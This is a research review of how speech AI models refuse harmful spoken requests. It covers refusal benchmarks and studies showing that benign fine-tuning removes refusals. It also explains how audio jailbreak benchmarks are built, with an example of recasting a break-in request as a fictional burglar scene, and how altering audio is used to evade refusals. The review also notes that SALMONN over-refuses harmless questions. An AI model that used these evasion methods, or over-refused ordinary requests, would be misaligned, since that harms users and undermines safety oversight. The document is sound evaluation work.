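VoiceBench now has results for 40 systems, of which 33 are open end-to-end models. Their refusal rates are distributed as follows:

| Refusal rate | Open end-to-end models |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 22 |
| 80% to 89% | 3 |
| 50% to 69% | 4 |
| Below 50% | 4 |

The four models with the lowest refusal rates are LLaMA-Omni, the original VITA, Mini-Omni and Moshi, all from the 2024 table. The next lowest are Mini-Omni2, Ichigo, Lyra-Base and Step-Audio. Kimi-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni refused all 520 requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused 98.65%, and the open cascades refused 98% to 99.8%.

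VITA's refusal rate rose from 26.73% in version 1.0 to 97.69% in version 1.5. Model size seems to matter little. A version of Ultravox with a one-billion-parameter Llama backbone refused 96.92% of harmful requests, while a later version with a 70-billion-parameter backbone refused 91.20%. In the Lyra family, the smaller model refused 80.00% and the larger one 59.62%.

The distribution may make open models look better than they are. Developers can submit their own models, and those with bad results have less reason to do so. Also, seven of the 33 entries are versions or settings of Ultravox, all of which refuse more than 90%. Of the other 26 models, 15 reach 90% and eight fall below 70%.

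Another reason for caution is that VoiceBench's requests have become too easy to reveal differences between the better models. Fifteen of the 33 models refuse more than 97% of the requests. The requests have been public since 2023 as part of AdvBench, so developers may have trained on them or on similar examples, perhaps unintentionally.

VocalBench appears to be harder for capable models. Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, GLM-4-Voice and Freeze-Omni all have refusal rates 11 to 17 percentage points lower there. Its judge accepts a wider range of refusals, which should raise the rates, so the most likely explanation is that its requests are less obviously harmful, though neither benchmark tests this directly. Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 do far better on VocalBench, which may be because its judge counts vague replies as refusals.

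### More natural requests

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tests the high scorers on requests that people might plausibly make, using real voices. Fifty-two researchers wrote and recorded the requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, starting from existing text benchmarks. The speaker says something harmful aloud, and a short typed question follows. In one example, the speaker says they want to buy an unregistered firearm, and the typed question is how to do so. In about 31% of the released material, the speaker states a stereotype, such as that women are less logical than men, and the question that follows is, for example, whether the model agrees.

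The judge, GPT-5.5, sorted the answers into four groups: safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe. "Safe by accident" means that the model misunderstood the request and said something harmless. VocalBench lacks this category, which matters for models like Mini-Omni. It also mattered for a much stronger model, OpenAI's closed GPT-realtime-2, which was the safest of the eight models tested but gave answers that were safe only by accident 9.9% of the time.

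The open models varied widely. Qwen3-Omni gave unsafe answers to 3.4% of requests, close to the proprietary models, none of which exceeded 3.1%. Mistral's Voxtral gave unsafe answers to roughly a quarter of requests, but to about 13% in English.

Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the models with a perfect score on VoiceBench, gave unsafe or controversial answers to as many as 44% of the requests with a spoken part. Controversial answers were most common for stereotypes, which a model can reasonably discuss without refusing, so the figure doesn't imply a refusal rate of 56%. The languages and the judge also differ from VoiceBench's. But Savoldi and colleagues also count Phi-4-Multimodal among the worst performers for plainly unsafe answers, so its perfect score doesn't extend to harmful requests in general.

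These newer results also show a gap between text and speech, though a smaller one than LLaMA-Omni's. Four of the five open models generally gave unsafe or controversial answers more often when the harmful part was spoken than when the whole request was typed. Even adding a recording of silence or background noise to a typed request raised the rate of such answers for most of them, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral. Qwen3-Omni was largely unaffected.

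Savoldi and colleagues did not test requests made entirely in speech, because they expected the models to understand them less well. Their figures therefore can't be compared closely with those from VoiceBench or VocalBench, but they are broadly consistent with the study by Han and colleagues. In that study, VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni each refused only about a quarter of harmful requests, whereas VITA-1.5 refused 98% on VoiceBench and Qwen2.5-Omni refused 72% on VocalBench. Han's requests came with video and were often harmful only in context, which makes them much harder to recognise as harmful.

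About a quarter of the open models on VoiceBench and one in twelve on VocalBench refuse less than 70% of explicitly harmful spoken requests. Such low refusal rates look considerably more common when the harm is less explicit, but studies of those requests cover too few open speech models to support an estimate.

### Models with no published safety score

Many speech models have no documented safety evaluation. Savoldi and colleagues searched the model cards, technical reports and papers of 38 speech models, 34 of them open, for terms such as "safety", "toxicity" and "jailbreak". They found a documented safety evaluation for eleven models. The documentation for three more addressed safety but didn't specify the languages tested. The models for which they found no evaluation include SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

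The search may have missed a few results, such as an AdvBench score in a long table in a technical report that uses none of the search terms. The survey also covered only the newest model in each family, so it doesn't show whether earlier versions had been tested.

A model can refuse well even if its developer reports no evaluation. Qwen2-Audio and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 both refuse about 97% of the requests in VoiceBench. Phi-4-Multimodal did poorly on RedVox even though Microsoft had tested it with speech in eight languages, the broadest coverage in the survey. Microsoft's test data isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests to find out why the results differ. SALMONN and MiMo-Audio appear in neither VoiceBench nor VocalBench, so anyone considering them would need to find another outside study or run the tests themselves.

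## Why do models trained without a safety step score low?

A low refusal rate has four plausible explanations. The model may never have learned to refuse. It may have inherited refusals from its backbone and lost them when its developers trained it on ordinary speech. It may still refuse typed requests but not spoken ones. Or training for natural conversation may have made it too agreeable.

The best-supported explanation is a problem specific to speech, because the lowest-scoring models on VoiceBench refuse most of the same requests when people type them. It is much less clear how that problem arises, because no published study seems to have tested one of these models' refusals at each stage of its training.

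### Models that never learned to refuse

The simplest explanation, that nobody taught the model to refuse, fits few of the models researchers have tested. Six of the end-to-end models in the original VoiceBench results accept typed requests, and all six refused at least 86% of the harmful ones. They must have learned to refuse, most likely through the safety training of their backbones.

Moshi is a better example of a model trained without a safety step because its backbone had no safety training, but its final tuning included refusals and it answers even ordinary questions poorly. Its low score therefore doesn't show how a capable model would score if it had never been trained on refusals.

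Block's *Dessa*, a full-duplex model that the payments company announced in October 2026, would be a cleaner test. Block trained it from scratch on recordings of human conversation, with no text and no pre-trained model. Dessa therefore inherited no refusals that could have been lost in training or failed to work on sound. If it answers harmful questions, the cause must be the recordings or any training Block added afterwards.

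It is hard to guess what such a model would do. People refuse each other in conversation by changing the subject or telling a friend that an idea is terrible, and a model that imitates them may sometimes do the same. But people also go along with things to be polite, and Block doesn't describe selecting recordings to teach the model when to refuse.

Dessa may also have too little knowledge to be of much help to a criminal. Block estimates that it was trained on hundreds of times fewer words than a large language model, and earlier speech-only models had very poor factual knowledge. However, Block says Dessa has a surprising amount of knowledge, and in one demonstration it supplies a film title that the user has forgotten.

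Block's announcement of Dessa includes no safety score, though it offers early access to a small group of safety researchers. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, describes the model as a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. He worries mainly about scams and impersonation, which refusal rates don't measure. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public weights or safety results for Dessa.

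Any results will matter beyond Dessa. Block trained it on a single rack of processors, an NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, so other fairly small teams could probably build speech models with no inherited refusals. Dessa also runs on a high-end laptop, so people could use a downloaded copy without any outside filter.

### Refusals lost in later training

Speech training might also make a backbone stop refusing harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* tests a similar case by further training Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, three finished speech models that already refused most harmful requests.

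The main training data was SD-QA, a set of 6,083 spoken factual questions recorded by native speakers with 11 regional English accents. The researchers froze each model's audio encoder and tuned only the backbone, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. They then played the models synthetic recordings of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and 939 more varied ones from SafetyBench, and a classifier marked the harmful answers. Because the requests were not disguised, the paper's "jailbreak success rate" is the attack success rate for plain requests.

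The researchers suspected that training on some harmless questions weakens a model's safety more than training on others. To find these questions, they converted every recording into a vector and measured how far each harmless question was from the nearest harmful request. They repeated this with different encoders, so that "near" could mean similar in wording, in sound, or according to the model's own encoder. They then trained each model on the nearest quarter of the questions and compared this with training on a random quarter.

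The selected questions don't look suspicious. For example, one encoder's vector for a question about when the polio vaccine was developed is very close to its vector for a request for instructions on hacking a corporate network.

The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent:

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
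| Random quarter | 5.4 | 13.9 | 5.2 |
| Nearest quarter, model's own encoder | 58.1 | 14.8 | 30.1 |
| Nearest quarter, wording | 87.1 | 20.2 | 9.4 |
| Nearest quarter, sound | 34.6 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Farthest quarter, wording | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Farthest quarter, sound | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.8 |

In the worst case, training on about 1,500 harmless questions raised the number of requests Kimi-Audio answered harmfully from 24 to 453 out of 520. The model could still reason. In reasoning tests on one badly affected version of each model, accuracy fell by about five percentage points for Kimi-Audio and four for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-Omni.

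The random samples are probably a better guide to ordinary speech training, since developers don't normally pick the questions closest to harmful ones. Tuning on a random quarter, half or three quarters of the data raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate to between 14% and 25%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's to between 5% and 12%. Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.4% after a quarter of the data, 2.9% after half (lower than before any tuning), and 32.7% after three quarters. Some of this variation may be chance.

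The damage also depends heavily on the dataset. Training on selected questions from MMSU, a spoken multiple-choice dataset, raised Kimi-Audio's rate to as much as 71%, but left Audio Flamingo 3 slightly below its starting point and Qwen2.5-Omni below 2%. In an exploratory test, adding café noise to the training recordings in Kimi-Audio's worst case cut its rate from 87.1% to 1.0%, and adding traffic noise cut it to 18.5%. The effect is worth worrying about, but it isn't an inevitable result of training on speech.

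Kimi-Audio changed less on SafetyBench, starting at 14% and peaking at about 27%. After random tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni did worse on SafetyBench than on AdvBench, rising from 3.4% to around 20%, so testing on AdvBench alone would have understated the damage to that model.

Training on MELD, a dataset that prompts the models to reason before answering, barely reduced their safety on AdvBench. The paper suggests that reasoning gives a model time to notice a harmful request and correct itself, and includes an example in which Qwen2.5-Omni seems to do so. This is plausible, but MELD also differs from the other datasets in ways besides its reasoning steps, and Qwen2.5-Omni was almost as safe after training on MMSU, whose answers are single letters.

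#### What happens inside the model

To find out what had changed, the researchers averaged the backbone's internal vectors for requests the original model refused, and did the same for requests it answered. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. They then measured how far each request's vector moved along this direction as the request passed through the backbone.

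In the original models, the signal rises sharply between layers 20 and 26 of 28. In Audio Flamingo 3, it reached about 186 at layer 26. After tuning on the quarter of the questions nearest in wording, the signal fell to about 34 and the attack success rate rose to 20%. After tuning on the nearest three quarters, it fell to about 8 and the attack success rate rose to 32%.

The paper concludes that the tuned models can still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. It bases this partly on the encoder having stayed frozen, so that the backbone received the same vectors as before tuning. That isn't sufficient, because the backbone presumably identifies which requests are harmful, and tuning changed the backbone. Better evidence is that a short written instruction to refuse harmful requests restored the refusals. A model that could no longer identify harmful requests could not have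 applied this instruction.

The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. The original model gave a harmful answer to only one of the 520 requests, so the "answered" average comes from a single example. The model's signal also doesn't track its behaviour closely. Tuning on the questions as audio left a signal of about 37 and an attack success rate of 9.4%, while tuning on their transcripts left a slightly stronger signal of about 42 but a higher attack success rate of 16.4%.

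#### Two remedies

The first remedy is to train on the harmless questions that are farthest from harmful ones. This worked well for Audio Flamingo 3, which became safer than before in every AdvBench test. It usually worked for Kimi-Audio, though training on the half of the dataset farthest in sound from harmful questions still raised the rate to 21.5%. It didn't fully protect Qwen2.5-Omni, which became less safe with almost any tuning.

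The other remedy, the written instruction, requires no retraining. It cut the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 65.6% to zero for one of the badly damaged versions of Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.1% to 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers to 5.9% of requests, more than before tuning. The researchers didn't apply the instruction to Kimi-Audio's 87.1% case, and they report its effect only on harmful requests, so it may also have made the models refuse harmless ones.

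#### Does this explain the low scorers?

These experiments show that training on harmless audio can destroy a model's refusals, but not that this happened to LLaMA-Omni or VITA. Before the experiments, the three models tested had already been through large amounts of speech training, and all of them still refused more than 90% of AdvBench prompts. According to the paper, they had inherited those refusals from text. If so, extensive speech training can leave refusals largely intact.

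A model's general design also doesn't predict how much it will forget. In *VocalNet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish models whose backbone produces both text and speech from models that attach separate speech components to the backbone. They argue that the first design is more prone to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Refusals on VocalBench don't follow that pattern. LLaMA-Omni has separate speech components but came last by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-Omni also has them, and refused almost exactly as often as GLM-4-Voice, which doesn't.

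### Refusals that work for text but not for speech

Speech training can't simply have erased LLaMA-Omni's refusals, because it still refused 98% of harmful requests in writing, against 11% in speech.

One possible reason for the gap is that safety training teaches a backbone to refuse certain patterns of vectors, all of which come from typed words. An adapter may turn the same words, when spoken, into vectors that are close enough for the backbone to understand the request but too different to trigger a refusal. This would also explain why adding a recording of silence or noise to a typed request made several models in RedVox less safe, even though the words hadn't changed.

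The most relevant experiment is again in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. The researchers trained two of their models on the same selected questions, either as recordings or as transcripts, and kept the other settings the same. They then tested all the versions on spoken harmful requests. With the nearest quarter of the data, the attack success rates on AdvBench were:

| | Before tuning (%) | Tuned on transcripts (%) | Tuned on recordings (%) |
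|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 16.4 | 9.4 |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the recordings made it less safe, while training it on the transcripts made it safer. The paper attributes this to the adapter, which compresses sound into vectors far from those the backbone uses for text. Training on recordings therefore changes the model where its refusals are weakest. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the backbone with little change, so its text and speech vectors are more alike, and training on either can weaken the same refusals.

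A comparison of two models can't establish this explanation, because the models differ in many ways besides their adapters, including the data their developers used to build them. The experiment does show that the form of the training data matters even when the words are identical.

The training data offers a good alternative explanation to mismatched vectors. Speech training sets consist mostly of spoken questions followed by helpful answers, so a model might learn to answer every spoken request while still refusing harmful typed ones. This explanation fits the Audio Flamingo 3 result just as well.

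A model whose backbone never changed should still fail to refuse spoken requests if the vectors are the problem, but not if the problem is what the backbone learned during speech training. *Freeze-Omni* (2024) describes such a model, whose developers trained the speech components without updating any of the language model's parameters. The model refused 86.5% of VocalBench's dangerous requests, so refusals learned from text can carry over to speech quite well.

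That counts somewhat against mismatched vectors as a general explanation, though it doesn't rule them out for other models. Freeze-Omni's developers trained it to process speech on 110,000 hours of transcribed recordings, which may have brought its speech vectors unusually close to those for text. A model with a hastily trained adapter could do much worse. Freezing the backbone isn't necessary either, because VocalNet-8B's developers adjusted its backbone and it still refused more often than Freeze-Omni.

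Mishearing probably doesn't explain LLaMA-Omni's gap, since the model understood most ordinary spoken questions. It may explain much of the gap for the original Mini-Omni, which is far weaker.

### Same backbone, opposite results

LLaMA-Omni and VocalNet-8B come close to a natural experiment. On VocalBench their refusal rates are 28% and 92%, yet they start from the same text model and the same speech encoder. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMA-Omni*, and Wang and colleagues describe these recipes:

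| | LLaMA-Omni | VocalNet-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Speech encoder | Whisper-large-v3, frozen | Whisper-large-v3, frozen |
| Speech training data | 200,000 spoken instructions with spoken responses | 732,000 spoken questions with responses, about 6,000 hours |
| Source of the data | Existing text instructions, rewritten and synthesised | VoiceAssistant-400K, generated by GPT-4o, and UltraChat |
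| Deliberate safety examples | None described | None described |

VocalNet's developers trained it in two stages. They first taught it to answer spoken questions in text by training the adapter and adjusting the backbone with LoRA, which they chose partly to preserve the backbone's existing knowledge and reasoning. They then froze the backbone and trained the components that produce speech. LLaMA-Omni's developers also appear to have adjusted their model's backbone, though how heavily each team changed it may still matter.

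A safety-trained backbone doesn't guarantee that a speech model will refuse, since LLaMA-Omni had one and still scored low. A model can also refuse most blunt requests without a dedicated safety step. VocalNet-8B had the highest refusal rate of the twelve models on VocalBench, and its developers describe no such step. VocalNet-1B, trained with the same recipe on a much smaller Llama backbone, also had a high refusal rate, so the 8B result is unlikely to be a fluke.

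We can't tell from this comparison which part of the recipe made the difference. VocalNet-8B had more than three times as many training examples as LLaMA-Omni, from different sources, and its developers may have changed the backbone less. The style of the data may also matter. Fang and colleagues rewrote LLaMA-Omni's instructions and responses to suit spoken conversation, and 200,000 examples of immediate, direct answers could teach a model to answer whatever it hears. This is a guess, but someone could test it by training each model on the other's data.

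VocalNet's data may also contain unintended refusals. GPT-4o generated VoiceAssistant-400K, and it would probably have declined any harmful questions in the set. Even a few hundred spoken examples might help preserve a backbone's refusals. Wang and colleagues have released their training data, so other researchers could count the refusals. Any such refusals aren't enough by themselves, because Mini-Omni's developers created VoiceAssistant-400K for their own model, which refused only 37% of VoiceBench's spoken requests. However, Mini-Omni is much smaller and understands far less.

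Wang and Liu also led the work on VocalBench, so VocalNet-8B's high score comes from its own developers' benchmark, which is a reason for caution. There is no sign that they designed the test to favour it, and LLaMA-Omni also came last on VoiceBench, which a different group built. But the size of the gap between the two models depends on both scores, so an outside test of VocalNet-8B's refusals would make the comparison more convincing.

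### Training for natural conversation

Training a model to be a better listener might make it less willing to refuse. A pleasant listener responds quickly and makes encouraging noises such as "yeah" and "mm-hm", but those noises are inappropriate when someone is asking for help with a crime.

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* while trying to improve the timing of two full-duplex models, Moshi and PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex is an extension of Moshi that lets developers set its role and voice. They wanted the models to stay silent when a user pauses to think, reply promptly when the user finishes, murmur at suitable moments, and respond quickly to interruptions.

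During training, the model generated several responses to each short clip of real conversation, and a program scored their timing. For replies and interruptions, a large text model also rated how relevant and natural the words were. These ratings were meant to keep the content from getting worse as the timing improved. Training then made responses that scored above the average for their clip more likely, while a penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. None of the scores specifically rewarded refusals.

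Ohashi and colleagues trained separate versions on two collections of recordings. Fisher consists of telephone conversations between randomly paired people. Seamless Interaction contains natural conversations and scenes improvised by professional actors.

To test the results, they had OpenAI's GPT-Realtime hold live conversations with each version. In the safety conversations, it made requests involving illegal activities, privacy, harassment and physical health, and kept up the pressure over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the transcripts and rated how well the model recognised the hazard, set boundaries and stuck to them. The average ratings, where higher is safer, were:

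| | Original model | After Fisher | After Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

Only the version of PersonaPlex trained on Fisher became less safe. It improved at the benchmark's other two skills, handling corrections and keeping track of the things under discussion, so a general decline in ability is an unlikely explanation. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the casual, cooperative style of Fisher's telephone calls overwrote some of the model's cautious behaviour.

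The drop is small, though. All the ratings for these skills are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each average comes from about 50 conversations. If so, a fall of 0.26 is a total of 13 points across all of them. Chance could explain a good part of that, and the paper gives no margin of error.

A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave more harmful help. In the example from Ohashi and colleagues, the original PersonaPlex had already failed to refuse. After training on Fisher, the model mostly produced encouraging fragments such as "Yeah". Those responses get a poor rating because they set no boundaries, but they give the user no instructions. A benchmark that counted harmful answers might have found no change, or even an improvement.

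Good results are ambiguous in the same way. Moshi's rating rose by 0.72 after training on Seamless, without added safety examples. Moshi may have become more cautious, but its instruction-following ratings also rose, and a model that can hold a coherent conversation is better able to state a boundary and repeat it.

The choice of recordings seems to matter more than conversational training itself. Training on Seamless generally improved the models' timing in live conversation more than training on Fisher did, and neither model became less safe. Ohashi and colleagues think Seamless's greater variety and more consistent structure may have helped. More natural timing does not seem to inevitably make models less cautious, since Seamless should then have done at least as much harm as Fisher.

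This kind of training also can't explain most of the low scores on VoiceBench. LLaMA-Omni and Mini-Omni weren't trained this way, and their problems are far larger than a quarter of a point on a rating scale. The training is more relevant to future full-duplex models, whose developers have a strong incentive to improve timing and may not retest refusals afterwards.

Ohashi and colleagues recommend adding safety to the rewards. Preference training could also include it. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, tuned a full-duplex model on more than 150,000 pairs of responses from spoken conversations, with another AI model choosing the better response in each pair. The pairs cover both what the model says and when it says it. Developers who already collect such comparisons could include harmful requests and mark a well-timed refusal as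 the better response, so that the model doesn't learn good timing only from conversations in which it should help.

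## Do models that refuse plain requests also resist jailbreaks?

Models that refuse plain harmful requests often fail to resist jailbreaks. GPT-4o Audio, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA each refused at least 96% of VoiceBench's plain harmful requests. On AJailBench, a set of spoken jailbreaks that Song, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), GPT-4o Audio refused 81%, Qwen2-Audio 45% and DiVA 25%. A low refusal rate on plain requests is a better guide to how a model will handle jailbreaks than a high one. LLaMA-Omni refused only 11% of VoiceBench's requests and 15% of AJailBench's.

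### How researchers build a jailbreak benchmark

A jailbreak benchmark starts with a list of harmful requests, like a refusal benchmark, but the researchers then apply one or more attacks to each request. For example, they might turn a question about how to get into a neighbour's flat without a key into a request for a scene in which a retired burglar teaches an apprentice how to do it. A synthesiser reads the result aloud, the model responds, and a judge labels the response. The score depends on which attacks the researchers picked, how many tries they allowed and how the judge defines success.

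Two scores on the same list of requests can measure different things, depending on the attacks used. A score on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests for text models, may measure either jailbreak robustness or plain refusal. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods, while a popular leaderboard from another Stanford group presents them without attacks and uses a different judge.

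The number of tries matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 99% chance within a hundred. But a 5% success rate could also mean that one request in twenty always works and the rest never do, so extra tries wouldn't help. Real models are probably somewhere in between. Results from a benchmark that allows one try per request don't show which case holds, so they may greatly understate what a patient attacker could do.

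*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three benchmarks considered here, uses 245,355 audio samples to compare 12 models under eight attack methods. Running the same attacks on every model makes the comparison fairer than one pieced together from separate papers. The number of samples matters less, since many recordings can contain the same request.

AJailBench is much smaller, with 1,495 spoken prompts in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. Song and colleagues took some of the prompts from research papers and posts on sites such as Reddit, and produced others with automatic jailbreak tools. They kept only prompts that had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They then used Google's synthesiser to turn these into speech in 118 voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents. They published the work at ACL, a leading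 conference on language processing, in July 2026, but the figures here come from their May 2025 preprint.

Song and colleagues made sure their test was hard by filtering the prompts this way. The scores therefore cover only attacks that had already worked on at least one good text model, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary jailbreak works.

The third test is part of *AHELM* (2025), a broad audio-language model benchmark from Stanford University, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hitachi America. Its safety test replays recordings from a 2024 study of voice jailbreaks against GPT-4o. Each model gets one try per recording, and a language model judges whether the response is a refusal. The scores are all consistent with a set of 180 recordings, which would make this by far the smallest of the three tests. At that size, a refusal rate near 50% would have a margin of error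 of about seven percentage points.

### The same models on both tests

Four models have published refusal rates on both VoiceBench and AJailBench, and two of the four are also in *AHELM*. VoiceBench and AJailBench both look for stock refusal phrases, so subtracting AJailBench's attack success rate from 100% gives a refusal rate of roughly the same kind as VoiceBench's. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused:

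| Model | Plain requests (VoiceBench) | Jailbreaks (AJailBench) | Jailbreaks (*AHELM*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 98.7 | 81.0 | 97.8 to 99.4 |
| DiVA | 98.3 | 24.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 11.3 | 14.8 | not tested |

The top three models are within two percentage points of each other on VoiceBench's plain requests but 56 points apart on AJailBench. Someone comparing DiVA and GPT-4o Audio on VoiceBench alone would have thought them equally safe.

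Part of each drop may come from the requests rather than the jailbreaks. One of AJailBench's categories covers requests for advice on medical and other decisions, which a model might answer even without a jailbreak. Song and colleagues didn't test plain versions of their prompts, so their results can't separate the effect of the disguise from that of the topic. The benchmarks may also have used different versions of GPT-4o Audio.

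The study by Feng and colleagues avoids this problem by using the same requests throughout. Its attacks roughly quadrupled the average share of unsafe answers, so disguising a request can by itself make a model much more likely to answer unsafely.

Qwen2.5-Omni is another model that handles plain requests safely but is less safe under attack. Before further tuning, it gave almost no harmful answers to AdvBench's plain requests, but it refused only 51.1% of the recordings in *AHELM*. The first result counts harmful answers and the second counts refusals, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

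The most likely reason for the gap is that the training examples behind most refusals are blunt requests, so models learn to recognise those. A story about a burglar contains the same information but looks like a creative-writing task. DiVA refuses almost everything in VoiceBench, so its failure on AJailBench can't be due to a general inability to refuse spoken requests.

### SpeechGPT, SALMONN and the problem of the judge

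Song and colleagues tested seven models and measured attack success rate as the share of responses without a stock refusal phrase. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each response violated OpenAI's usage policies and rate its relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Judged a policy violation (%) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 94.5 | 84.9 | 2.24 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 85.2 | 74.7 | 2.83 |
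| DiVA | 75.2 | 58.0 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 55.2 | 66.4 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.8 | 77.3 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 19.0 | 35.0 | 2.43 |
| SALMONN | 13.7 | 57.7 | 1.53 |

SpeechGPT comes last by either measure. Its attack success rate was above 90% in all ten categories and reached 100% for deceiving governments. It dates from 2023 and is built on the original LLaMA, a pre-trained text model without safety training, which makes it one of the few tested models that may never have properly learned to refuse. Its relevance score is low, though, so some of its "successful" responses were probably useless to an attacker.

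SALMONN is at the other extreme, with the lowest attack success rate of the seven. Song and colleagues call it extremely strict and say it often fails to give helpful answers to harmless questions. The benchmark's five measures don't include an over-refusal rate, so it's hard to tell how often this happens, but the relevance scores offer some support for their claim. Refusing lowers a model's relevance score, but GPT-4o Audio refused nearly as often as SALMONN and still scored 2.43 to SALMONN's 1.53, so many of SALMONN's responses apparently had little to do with the prompt.

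By contrast, the GPT-4o judge marked 57.7% of SALMONN's responses as violations. If both figures are right, at least 44% of SALMONN's responses contained a refusal phrase but still broke the rules. That is possible, but "strict" would then be a poor description of SALMONN.

But the judge also appears to be wrong. In the harassment and discrimination category, 95.5% of GPT-4o Audio's responses contained a refusal phrase, and they resembled standard refusals more closely than its responses in any other category. The judge nevertheless gave them an average toxicity score of 3.8 out of 5, the second-highest of the model's ten categories, and marked 35% of them as violations. A polite refusal isn't toxic, so the judge's scores probably depended partly on the request, as Llama-3-8B's did in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

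The phrase list can miss refusals that are worded differently. Song and colleagues note that GPT-4o Audio often deflects a request without openly refusing it, for example by recommending a licensed healthcare professional. This may explain why the model's attack success rate was 38.8% for advice on decisions but only 4.5% for harassment.

Neither measure is good enough to rank the models in the middle of the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash is third-best by refusal phrases but second-worst by policy violations, and DiVA looks worse than Qwen2-Audio on the first measure but better on the second. SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni are weak on both measures, while GPT-4o Audio is comparatively strong on both. GPT-4o Audio's result is more impressive because Song and colleagues chose prompts that had succeeded against OpenAI's own models.

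#### When fewer refusals don't mean more harm

The judge also complicates one of AJailBench's main findings. Song and colleagues made a harder version of the test, AJailBench-APT+, by altering the recordings. A search program looked for combinations of changes, such as stretching the speech or fading it in and out, that made a model's response least like a refusal. The researchers limited the changes so that people could still understand the words.

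Attack success rates rose for all five models in this test, by between 3.5 and 12.6 percentage points. Song and colleagues conclude that the changes made the models significantly less safe. Yet the share of responses judged to be policy violations fell for all five:

| Model | Attack success rate, original → altered (%) | Policy violations, original → altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6 → 43.3 | 57.7 → 47.1 |
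| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 → 52.6 | 66.4 → 53.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 → 67.4 | 58.0 → 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 → 73.7 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 23.5 → 31.4 | 35.0 → 24.9 |

The responses also became less relevant for every model. A simple explanation is that the altered recordings were harder for the models to follow, so they refused less often and gave fewer harmful answers and more useless ones. The search would have encouraged this, because it rewarded any response that didn't resemble a refusal, even a useless one. The average toxicity score rose slightly for four of the models, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it comes from the same questionable judge.

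The attack success rates on the original recordings also don't match those in the main results. SALMONN's is 35.6% in this test but 13.7% in the main results. The preprint doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the effect of altering the sound. These problems make AJailBench-APT+ unreliable evidence that small changes to a recording make models more dangerous.

### Does text safety training carry over to spoken jailbreaks?

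Song and colleagues report that safety was highly consistent between text and audio, and conclude that adding audio doesn't make the underlying language model less safe. This seems to contradict the VoiceBench results, where LLaMA-Omni refused far more typed requests than spoken ones.

Their own figures are less consistent than they suggest. They gave the written prompts to text-only models and compared the results with those of the corresponding speech models. The attack success rates were:

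| Speech model | Text-only counterpart, typed (%) | Speech model, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8 | 55.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 31.7 | 19.0 |

The differences range from about 10 to 18 percentage points. Three of the models were safer with speech, while LLaMA-Omni was less safe, as it was on VoiceBench.

The gap for LLaMA-Omni is much smaller here partly because the prompts had already jailbroken ChatGPT. LLaMA-Omni's text-only counterpart refused only about a third of them, so switching to speech could remove few refusals. The drop could be much larger on VoiceBench's plain requests, because the model refused nearly all of them in writing. A jailbreak benchmark is therefore poorly suited to finding refusals that fail to carry over from text to speech.

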